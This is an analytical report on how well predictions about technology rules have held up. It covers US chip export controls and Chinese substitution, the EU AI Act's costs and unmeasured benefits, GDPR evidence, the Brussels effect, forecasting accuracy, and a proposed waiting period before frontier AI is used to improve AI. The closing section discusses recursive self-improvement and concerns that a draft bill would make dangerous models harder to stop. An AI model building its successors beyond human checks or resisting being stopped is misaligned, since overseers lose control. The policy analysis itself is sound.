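From April 2025, the US government changed its policy on Nvidia's chip sales to China several times, and the Chinese government often responded by refusing the chips.

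| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | The US says it will grant licences |
| August 2025 | President Trump confirms that Nvidia will pay the government 15% of the revenue |
| Second half of 2025 | China tells companies not to buy the H20 |
| December 2025 | The US announces that it will allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
| August 2026 | China lets ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s |
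| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the chips to China |

Nvidia sold very few H20s under the new licences, earning about $50 million from them by November 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2025), a summary of an Nvidia quarterly report. The US government had also approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that none had bought any by mid-May 2026 because the Chinese government objected. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the US extended licences to more buyers in July.

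When deliveries began in August, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Brookings said in June that American companies had "exactly zero market share" in China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position. Nvidia also assumed in August that it would earn nothing from data-centre chips in China that quarter. It then sold $2.4 billion worth there, so both were too pessimistic in the short run. But those sales were only about 2% of the $115.8 billion Nvidia earned that quarter, and the company left such sales out of its next forecast.

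The reversals may have encouraged China to refuse the chips. Brookings argues that the Chinese authorities learned from the H20 that the US government could cut off a chip just after Chinese developers had come to rely on it. This is plausible, but Brookings infers the motive from China's behaviour, and the other motives it suggests, such as protecting Chinese chip designers, would lead to the same refusals.

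According to Brookings, the Trump administration had hoped that Chinese companies would become dependent on slightly outdated American chips and not bother to develop their own. That plan could work only if China let its companies buy the chips.

### How far China has replaced imports

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which are said to be comparable to the H20. At least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips.

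Chinese chips can reach a 50% share of the domestic market without replacing half of the computing power China would have imported, because their share also rises when imports fall. In a hypothetical example, a country buys 900,000 foreign chips and 100,000 domestic ones in one year. The next year it can get only 300,000 foreign chips and makes 300,000 itself. The domestic share rises from 10% to 50%, but the country gets 40% fewer new chips, and it loses even more computing power if the domestic ones are slower. Chinese chips can therefore make up half of the domestic market while Huawei's output is only a few percent of Nvidia's.

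China aimed to supply 70% of its own demand for chips of all types by the end of 2025, but it reached about 30%.

Chinese companies have made faster progress in chipmaking equipment. The first CSIS study estimated their share of the equipment bought in China in 2023 at 9.6%, and cited an industry estimate of 15%. The second study gives 25% for 2024 and 35% for 2025. These estimates may measure different things, because a rise from at most 15% to 25% in one year is very fast.

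The second study also says that the 35% exceeded China's official target of 30%. But according to the first, that target applied to equipment for the fairly advanced 20- to 14-nanometre generations. Most of the recent gains were probably in equipment for older generations, so China may not have met the target.

The remaining bottlenecks affect the most advanced chips. One is the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that held back Huawei's output in 2025. Another is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it cannot export them to China. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built one with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older machines, but it is a laboratory machine and still far from reliable production. Huawei hopes to avoid needing EUV by stacking chips, which it says will match TSMC's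 most advanced planned generation by 2031.

### Whether the controls caused the substitution

China sought self-sufficiency in semiconductors long before the 2022 controls. A 2006 government plan called for it, and in 2015 officials set targets for individual types of equipment, including a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese equipment maker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending by eight Chinese equipment makers was growing very quickly before the controls and has grown slightly more slowly since.

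CSIS's earlier study compares chips with solar cells and electric vehicles, two industries in which the United States applied no export controls. China came to dominate the production of solar cells and the machines that make them. Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors, and more than 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory come from China. Foreign companies that sell freely to China can therefore help create their own rivals.

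The comparison with solar equipment shows that China can build strong industries without being cut off from foreign suppliers. It cannot show how quickly China would have replaced foreign AI chips without controls, because chipmaking equipment is far more complex than solar equipment. CSIS itself warns against drawing firm conclusions from the comparison.

Crosignani and colleagues offer a better test because they compared Chinese companies under the same national policy, only some of which were on the American lists. After being listed, companies formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than unlisted companies did. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, which suggests that they replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. The Chinese government may have pushed the listed companies harder to buy domestic products, but the two groups had not been diverging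 before the listings.

The listed companies also seem to have bought more from other countries. Revenue rose at non-American firms that supplied them, especially those in countries allied with the United States. American sellers therefore lost some business to firms in allied countries as well as to Chinese competitors.

Fear of export controls had an effect before the controls applied. In April 2018 the US government cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips. The following year the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production, although no significant American controls applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign. Comparing China before and after October 2022 would miss this reaction and understate the total effect of the controls.

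The controls probably did more to create customers for Chinese chips than to improve the chips. For decades, Chinese companies had resisted official pressure to buy domestic chips because foreign ones were usually better. By making foreign supply unreliable, the controls gave them a commercial reason to switch, as the later CSIS study argues. But the controls also cut Chinese equipment makers off from American parts and expertise, which made it harder to produce good alternatives. The combined effect over a decade is unknown.

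### Verdicts

| Prediction | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia, 2022: $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter | Held as an upper limit, but most of the loss did not occur |
| Nvidia, April 2025: $5.5 billion charge for the H20 | Borne out, 22% too high |
| Nvidia, August 2026: no data-centre revenue from China | Wrong, $2.4 billion |
| Jefferies: $44–62 billion less data-centre revenue | Unmeasured |
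| Huang: controls encourage Chinese alternatives | Borne out in direction, size unmeasured |
| Huang: controls freeze American companies out of China | Borne out for AI chips by November 2026, wrong for equipment up to 2024 |
| Trump administration: H200 sales keep China dependent | Overtaken, because China refused most of the chips |
| TrendForce: 50% domestic share of AI chips in 2026 | Unmeasured |

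Huang's second prediction came true partly because of China's own refusals, which his warning, as Fortune reported it, did not mention.

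## Predicted benefits and why few were measured

Most of the predictions that researchers have managed to check concern costs, dates and coverage, while the benefits that justified the rules remain largely unmeasured. One reason is that nobody has to publish an account of the harm an AI rule prevented, whereas Nvidia, for example, had to tell its investors what the H20 restrictions cost it.

### Four benefits without numbers

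The draft impact assessment for the AI Act gave costs in euros per application. Its list of benefits, which the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board attached to its opinion, contained no figures.

| Predicted benefit | Who gains | Label in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
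| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

"Not quantifiable" meant that a figure was impossible to calculate. The staff's example was the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. "Not directly quantifiable" meant that they could in theory have calculated a figure with much more data or many assumptions.

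The staff held benefits to a higher standard than costs, since their cost estimate also depended on large assumptions, such as that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk. A forecaster can also predict how many violations a rule will prevent without assigning them a monetary value. For example, the staff could have predicted how far the Act would narrow the gap between the rates at which hiring software selects men and women.

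The published assessment did cite one large benefit, in a footnote. The European Parliament's research service had estimated that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and create 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The GDP figure is about 590 times the highest estimate of what high-risk AI providers would spend on compliance in 2025, so even 1% of it would exceed those costs. But the research service compared a common framework with differing national laws, and nobody knows which laws the member states would have passed. It also did not estimate the effects of this Act specifically.

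### Indicators of success

In its first opinion, the Board asked the staff to make clear "what success would look like" and to choose indicators for measuring it. In the published version, the staff described success as European AI free of rights violations and of incidents that physically harm people. This is a poor test because a single accident would count as failure even if the Act had prevented many others.

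The indicators the staff chose are more useful and include the number of serious incidents, recalls of AI systems, the share of companies using AI, total AI investment and public trust. But the staff set no target for any of them, just as US officials never said how far China's AI should fall behind.

Statisticians and market researchers would measure AI use and investment even if the Act did not exist. The indicators closest to the Act's purpose, incidents and recalls, depend on reports from companies and authorities, and no official count of either appears to be public. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the duty to report serious incidents applies from 2 August 2026. But that duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, whose main obligations start in December 2027, so there are probably few reports so far. The Commission planned to evaluate the Act five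 years after it began to apply, which would be the end of 2032 for the first high-risk rules.

### Trust and uptake

The Commission expected the Act to increase the use of AI in two ways. Customers would trust AI more and buy more of it, and suppliers would find it easier to launch products once they knew what the law required.

AI use rose on average across European countries from 2021 to 2025, though smaller firms used it less than larger ones in every country, according to Colajanni (2026) in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the business association Eurochambres. In an EU survey reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers organise work. Another 21% planned to.

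No one can confidently credit the Act with any of this growth. Most of it came before any part of the Act applied, and the high-risk rules, which were supposed to create the trust, still do not apply. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave companies a much more obvious reason to try AI. The Act also has the same start dates in every member state, so there is no unregulated EU country to compare with the others. The large differences Colajanni found between countries must mostly have other causes.

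The survey also gives some reason to doubt the Commission's view that the Act would raise uptake by increasing trust. According to The Brussels Times, the main barriers to wider use are high costs and a shortage of skills. If distrust is a smaller obstacle, removing it will not increase uptake much. Uptake has risen, as the Commission predicted, but the Act's effect on it has not been measured.

### The first review of the bans

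Every year, the European Commission must check whether the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. It published the first such review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May. Staff sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database by which part of the Act might apply.

Almost half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. About 10% involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Staff examined about 30%, roughly 1,100 incidents, in more detail. Two thirds of these involved practices that were banned or might deserve a ban, and the rest were in the Act's high-risk areas.

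The review found that the original eight bans did not cover AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on manipulative AI did not apply to these systems, because they do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. A ninth ban now covers them.

This tested what the bans cover but could not show whether they reduce harm. The incidents date from January 2024 to May 2025, so only the last four months fall after the bans took effect, and authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. The database also uses AI to collect mostly news reports from around the world, so if journalists write more about deepfakes, the number of recorded incidents rises even if the number of victims does not. The European Commission acknowledged that the reports were incomplete and often too brief to classify, so it gave only approximate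 shares.

The Commission also consulted the public and received 547 responses. Only slightly more than 10% proposed new bans, but staff counted people who did not comment on the question as satisfied with the list. According to the review, a more substantive evaluation would be possible only after the bans had applied for at least a year.

### What individuals gained from the GDPR

Researchers have had much longer to look for benefits from the GDPR, but they have mostly studied its effects on firms. Johnson suggests that economists have documented the law's unintended consequences and perhaps neglected the intended ones.

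The best evidence of a benefit comes from the study of Microsoft's cloud customers, in which European companies' data storage fell by 26% relative to that of American companies in the law's second year. Storing less data gives a company's customers some privacy, but the company loses data that can be useful, and the study cannot show which effect is larger. Websites' use of outside suppliers also fell, but the privacy gain was short-lived because that use had mostly recovered by the end of 2018.

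A small group of internet users also used their new rights to refuse consent to data collection. In a test that Johnson describes, researchers asked 15 firms for the personal data they held. Almost all replied quickly, but the answers did not include everything the law requires.

Before the GDPR applied, Maciej Sobolewski and Michał Paliński surveyed Polish university students and estimated that four of these rights were together worth €6.50 per person per month. For about 450 million people, that would be €35 billion a year, 15 times the €2.3 billion that the Commission had expected businesses to save. But students in one country may not represent all Europeans, and they were valuing the rights as described to them, before anyone had seen how well companies would respect those rights.

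*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 125 studies of EU data protection law published up to March 2022. Most relied on public data or what people said about themselves. Several surveys from around the GDPR's introduction found that people knew more about privacy law, and some found that they worried less. However, a survey of more than 26,000 European internet users found that knowing more about the law did not reduce people's concerns. Yearly surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in general awareness of privacy or in the feeling of control over personal data.

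The Commission expected the AI Act to increase trust, but the GDPR, the closest precedent, did not reliably make people feel safer. How safe people feel is also a weak measure of how well they are protected, since someone who learns how much data companies collect may reasonably become more worried.

Nobody appears to have established whether the GDPR reduced harms such as identity theft. Counting data breaches does not help much, because the law requires companies to report them, which could raise the number of known breaches even while the true number falls.

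### The Brussels effect

Supporters also expected the AI Act to have benefits beyond Europe. The Commission's staff wrote that European AI would become "the world reference standard". The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules to other countries the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that companies would sell products that comply with parts of the Act in countries that do not require it (the de facto effect), and that other governments would copy parts of the Act (the de jure effect).

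They gave five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

1. The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
2. EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects.
3. The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them.
4. Demand and supply do not react strongly if compliance makes products more expensive or less capable.
5. Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant version everywhere.

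To illustrate the last condition, suppose that complying outside the EU would cost a company €2 million a year in extra work and lost sales, and that maintaining a separate version would cost €5 million. The company will sell the compliant version worldwide. If compliance makes the product worse and the cost of complying outside the EU rises to €10 million, the company will make two versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect most likely for products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Alex Engler predicted a more limited effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He agreed about regulated products, but expected hiring software to follow EU rules worldwide only when it was part of an international platform such as LinkedIn. A developer that builds separate models for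 each country could easily skip the costly steps outside the EU. Engler was more confident about chatbots, expecting most websites to tell all visitors that they were talking to an AI. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a modest chance that companies would extend such disclosures beyond the EU.

### Separate versions for Europe

The predictions about high-risk systems are untested because the rules for those systems do not apply yet. The transparency rules have applied since August 2026, so researchers could compare what chatbots disclose to European and American users. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

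Evidence from the GDPR suggests that companies often treat Europeans separately. Johnson describes a study of how websites treated visitors from the United States. European sites with a mainly European audience cut outside suppliers for American visitors too, but non-European sites with a mainly non-European audience cut very few. An earlier study found that non-European sites with few European users made deep cuts for visitors from France. Many of these sites apparently showed Europeans a different version.

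AI companies have also treated Europe differently from other markets, by releasing products there late or, in Meta's case, by barring EU companies from using some models directly. These cases show that withholding a product from the EU sometimes costs a company less than changing it for everyone to meet EU rules. Most of them happened before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, so they are not evidence of the Act's own effects.

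General-purpose models are harder to split into separate versions for different markets. A developer that tests a model for the EU has also tested it for everyone else who uses it. But the largest developers were testing for dangerous capabilities before the EU required it, so only testing added because of the requirement would count as a Brussels effect.

### Laws in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it places extra duties on AI used in sensitive areas, which it calls "high-impact" AI, and requires companies to label some AI-generated content. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, whereas the EU's original proposal had fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover.

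The Colorado AI Act was the closest US copy of the EU's high-risk rules, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. California and New York, like the EU, regulate the developers of the largest models. Their threshold of 10^26 FLOP is the one President Biden used in October 2023, before the EU had adopted its own, so the two states may have drawn more on federal policy than on EU law.

ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) accepts that the AI Act is increasingly spreading to other countries but calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". ITIF campaigns against such rules, so it has a reason to emphasise their reach. Its objection is still useful, because copying a law is a benefit only if the law is good.

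The GDPR had a stronger de jure effect. By early 2023, 162 countries had data privacy laws, 42 more than in 2017. The GDPR did not cause all of these laws, but it gives governments a reason to imitate it by letting personal data flow freely from the EU to countries with adequate protection. The AI Act has no comparable incentive.

| Prediction | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Siegmann and Anderljung: some countries adopt EU-inspired AI rules | Borne out, with weaker penalties in South Korea |
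| Siegmann and Anderljung: companies sell some EU-compliant high-risk AI elsewhere | Unmeasured, because the rules start in 2027 |
| Engler: most websites disclose chatbots worldwide | Unmeasured |
| Commission: European AI becomes the world reference standard | Unmeasured, with little sign of it so far |

### Why costs are easier to find

The Act's costs are easier to record than its benefits. A company that pays a consultant to document its software has an invoice, but a job applicant whom the software would have rejected unfairly without the Act does not know that the law helped her. Companies also have a reason to add up and publicise their costs, while the people a rule protects are scattered and usually unaware that it protects them.

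This distorts any record of checked predictions. Suppose a rule costs companies €100 million and prevents €300 million of harm, and researchers can document 80% of the costs but only 5% of the benefits. They will find €80 million of costs and €15 million of benefits, and the rule will look like a failure. The lack of evidence can also protect a useless rule, because nobody can show that it failed to produce the promised benefits. Some costs, such as products that nobody developed because of the rule, are as hard to see as benefits.

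Environmental economists have measured benefits more often. Most of the comparisons in Morgenstern's summary were about benefits or effectiveness, partly because instruments can measure pollution before and after a rule takes effect. AI regulators rarely have an equivalent measurement from before the rule.

Serious harms may also be too rare for a simple count to show a benefit. Suppose there are 7,400 high-risk systems, one in 1,000 causes a serious incident each year, and the Act halves that rate. The expected number of incidents falls from 7.4 to 3.7 a year. Chance alone typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 3.3 (the square root of 7.4 + 3.7), so comparing one year before the Act with one year after could not show that it worked. Ten years of data from each period would be enough, with a difference of 37 and a typical chance variation of about 10.5, but AI would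 have changed greatly in the meantime.

### How researchers could measure benefits

Staggered start dates would help most with measuring benefits. American states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so economists could compare states with and without them. According to Johnson, they found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1%. The AI Act's two dates for high-risk systems are only eight months apart and apply to different kinds of systems, so they offer a much weaker comparison. Colorado's new law, due to take effect in January 2027, could allow a better one if neighbouring states do not pass similar laws.

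Incident data would be more useful as a rate than as a count. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while the number of systems in use triples, the rate has halved. The Commission's 2021 plan included incidents as a share of applications in use, but calculating that share requires a count of those applications. Authorities would also need incident data from before the rules apply, collected in the same way as the later data. The postponement gives them until December 2027 to gather it.

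Auditors can measure the effects of rules without waiting for rare accidents by testing matched systems. An auditor could send hiring software pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, before and after the rules take effect, and do the same with similar software sold outside the EU. If the software selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women, 2,000 pairs would normally be enough to distinguish this gap from chance. The audit measures discrimination even if applicants don't notice it and companies don't report it.

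The Brussels effect would complicate such a comparison. If the AI Act leads a company to make its software fairer everywhere, comparing the European and foreign versions will show no difference. Auditors would therefore also need to test software from companies that do not sell in Europe.

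## Building a forecast for a future AI rule

Costs are easier to document than benefits, so a forecast of a rule's cost is more likely to get a proper test. A forecaster can combine the parts of a cost prediction in one formula:

expected cost in a year = probability that the rule applies that year × number of AI systems × share covered × compliance rate × added cost per system

The compliance rate is the share of covered systems whose providers follow the rule. The added cost excludes what providers would have spent without the rule. The formula leaves out costs to companies that only use the systems, and indirect losses such as products that nobody launches because of the rule.

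### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the average of each factor gives the correct average cost only if the factors are independent, which they rarely are. Strict enforcement, for example, would probably raise both the compliance rate and the amount each provider spends. Suppose strict and lax enforcement are equally likely. Under strict enforcement, 90% of providers comply, at €18,600 per system, and under lax enforcement, 30% comply, at €6,500. Spending per covered system is then €16,740 in the strict case and €1,950 in the lax case, which averages €9,345. Multiplying the average compliance rate by the average cost gives 60% × €12,550 = €7,530, which is 19% too low.

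The error goes the other way when one factor rises as another falls. If authorities interpret "high-risk" broadly, many of the extra systems will probably be simple ones that cost less to document. If a rule is equally likely to cover 5,000 systems at €20,000 each or 15,000 at €10,000 each, the average total cost is €125 million, but multiplying the averages gives €150 million.

Cost also affects whether a rule applies, because legislators are more likely to postpone or narrow a rule that looks expensive. A forecaster should therefore estimate the other four factors on the assumption that the rule applies. If those four are linked, it is safer to calculate the cost for each scenario, such as strict and lax enforcement, and average the results.

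### The EU's high-risk rules in 2028

The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems are due to apply from 2 December 2027, so 2028 would be their first full year. The last column of the table shows how the result changes if one factor takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this factor changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
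| Probability that the rules apply | 60% | 80% | 95% | €73–115 million |
| New AI systems in 2028 | 75,000 | 170,000 | 380,000 | €43–217 million |
| Share that is stand-alone and high-risk | 8% | 13% | 20% | €60–150 million |
| Compliance rate | 30% | 50% | 90% | €58–175 million |
| Added cost per system | €6,500 | €11,000 | €18,600 | €57–164 million |
| Result | €7 million | €97 million | €1.2 billion | |

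None of these inputs is a measurement, and the probability and the compliance rate are judgements. Only three of the ten AI measures compared earlier applied as planned, but several of the others had weaker legal footing than a date fixed in an adopted EU law. The low value for the probability is 60% because the remaining standards could still be late. The best precedents for compliance don't provide a usable rate for the AI Act. Few employers published audits under New York City's hiring law, and most companies in one survey did not yet comply with the GDPR when it began to apply.

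The other inputs come from assumptions by the Commission and its consultants. The high number of systems follows from the Commission's 2021 calculation. The low number assumes one new system a year from each of the about 75,000 AI developers implied by the Commission's 2025 document. Coverage starts from the earlier estimate that 10% to 25% of systems are high-risk. The table reduces that share by a fifth, which is another guess, because systems in regulated products have until August 2028 to comply. The cost per system ranges from the Commission's figure to its consultants' figure.

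The lowest and highest results are very unlikely, because all five inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. To allow for this, a forecaster can take the logarithm of high divided by low for each of the four quantities (1.62, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.05), square the logarithms, add them and take the square root. This gives 2.41, so the combined range spans a factor of about 11 (e^2.41) instead of 109. If the rules apply, the middle estimate is €122 million, with a range of about €37 million to €405 million. If each input has an 80% chance of falling within its range, the total has roughly the same chance of falling within this one.

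The number of AI systems contributes most to the spread, about 46% of the sum of squares. The €97 million in the table is 80% of €122 million, to account for possible postponement. It is not a likely outcome, because the rules will either apply and cost roughly €122 million or be postponed and cost almost nothing.

The €122 million is also a median, which is lower than the average because the cost can be further above it than below it. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, the average is about €190 million. Multiplying by 80% gives an expected cost of about €150 million, which is the better figure for a budget. All these figures are below the "few hundred million euros" suggested earlier, mainly because they assume only half of providers comply. With full compliance and products included, the middle values would give about €300 million.

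It may be possible to check the forecast's quantities before anyone measures costs, because most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will have to register them in an EU database. The number registered in 2028 should roughly equal the number of systems times the share covered times the compliance rate, or about 11,000 in the middle case. If only 2,000 are registered, the forecast was probably much too high, though it would be unclear from the count alone whether there were few high-risk systems or many unregistered ones.

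### How well people predict the effects of policies

Most of the evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from experiments, where the outcome is clear and researchers can collect predictions beforehand. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid people in different ways to press keys on a keyboard, in 18 conditions. They showed 213 academic economists the results for no payment, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points, and asked them to predict the other 15. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that a straight line drawn between the three known results was at least as accurate as the economists. For experiments on "nudges" (light interventions such as reminders or clearer letters), the paper's simple model predicted no effect from any of them.

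Government nudges are closer to regulation. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) uses the records of 126 randomised trials by two US nudge units, covering more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%. Before the results were public, 237 people predicted the average effect, and their median forecast was 4 points.

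| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers with no field experiments | 86 | 5.0 points |
| Researchers with at least five | 42 | 3.5 points |
| Staff of nudge units | 28 | 1.95 points |
| Actual average effect | | 1.4 points |

The researchers may have relied too much on published studies, where the average effect was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers write up and publish trials without a significant result only about 10% of the time. The nudge unit staff underestimated the average effect in the published studies, predicting 3.3 points. Each group seems to have generalised from the results it knew best. A forecast of an AI rule's effects based on published studies of the GDPR could be too high for the same reason.

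Overestimation is common in other fields too. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts covering all 100 projects on an online prediction platform from 2020 to 2024. Results were known for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, although larger forecasts tended to go with larger effects. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

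This seems to conflict with the good performance of the nudge unit staff. Perhaps they predicted well because they had seen the results of many similar programmes, which subject specialists may never have done. If so, people who have run compliance programmes for medical devices may predict the AI Act's costs better than AI experts. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people with a record of accuracy. For example, if past forecasts of similar effects averaged 4 points and the actual effects averaged 1.4, a new forecast of 5 points would shrink to 5 × 1.4 ÷ 4 = 1.75 points.

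AI models can now make such forecasts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing effects on different outcomes. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave an error of 0.082. The models' 80% ranges contained the true result about 80% of the time.

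All but two of the 39 papers in Vivalt's initial sample were randomised trials. The exceptions were about school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, and AI laws resemble these two more than the rest. Predicting whether a law will start on time is closer to geopolitical forecasting. Vivalt cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute showing that AI has been doing better than humans at geopolitical forecasting, but this does not prove that AI is equally good at predicting AI legislation.

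### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a yes-or-no forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0. An 80% forecast that the EU's high-risk rules will apply in 2028 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they do and 0.8² = 0.64 if they don't.

Overstating confidence worsens the expected score. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who states 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while one who rounds up to 100% can expect 0.20. A single result is mostly luck, so the score is useful only as an average over many questions. A forecaster who gave each of the ten AI measures compared earlier a 90% chance of applying as planned would have averaged 0.57, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

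Log error suits quantities such as cost. If the high-risk rules apply and cost €250 million in 2028, the middle estimate of €122 million has a log error of ln(122 ÷ 250) = −0.72, so it is too low by a factor of about two. On the same scale, the median forecast for the government nudges had an error of +1.05, and the nudge unit staff's median forecast had an error of +0.33.

The probability and the cost estimate should be scored separately. If the rules are postponed, the 80% forecast gets a bad Brier score, but the €122 million estimate is overtaken by events and gets no score. Scoring the expected cost of €97 million would mix the two, and that figure would count as an error even if the forecaster had estimated the cost of the rules exactly.

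### A waiting period for AI that improves AI

A proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much harder to forecast than the EU law, which has been adopted and has a published text. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

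The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor, which then builds the next. A company with a frontier model that has "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic will itself wait 14 days and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company can still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

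A forecast of what the waiting period would do needs at least five predictions:

1. Whether Congress passes a law with a waiting period, and when it takes effect.
2. Which companies and models it covers.
3. How much it slows the development of the next model.
4. How companies adapt, and whether developers outside the law catch up.
5. Whether the extra time makes AI safer.

A proposed rule may not be enacted. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly", although Parekh notes that the heads of several rival companies backed his September essay within hours. The details of a proposal could also change. In October, safety advocates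 objected that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

A forecaster might estimate a 25% chance that Congress will pass a law on frontier AI by the end of 2027, a 30% chance that such a law would include a waiting period, and a 60% chance that the waiting period would be in force by then. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance that a waiting period will be in force by that date. All three numbers are judgements, but they are specific enough to dispute one at a time.

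#### How much a wait would slow development

A 75-day wait would delay the next model by less than 75 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous one. The delay depends on how much the new model speeds up their work. If it multiplies their speed by *s*, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
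| 1.3 times | 3 days | 17 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 50 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 68 days |

This calculation assumes that the speed-up applies to all of the work. Researchers could reduce the delay by first doing tasks for which the older model is good enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain less than three months (6 × 14 = 84 days), on the generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits. With a speed-up of 1.3 times, the gain would be about 19 days.

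Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. His calculation is a good argument that 14 days is too short to achieve much by itself, but the table also supports the design in one respect. A wait slows research only a little while AI contributes modestly to it, and much more once AI does most of it, which is when Amodei considers a wait most necessary. Nobody outside the companies can say which row of the table applies today. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how much more code its engineers now ship, but the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress.

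The forecast also depends on what would happen without the rule. If Anthropic would have waited 14 days anyway, a 75-day requirement adds only 61 days for that company. State laws could also change. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Amodei wants a federal law to leave states free to go further, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports that position. A state might then adopt a longer wait, and a forecaster would have to separate its effect from that of the federal law.

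#### Which past cases are informative

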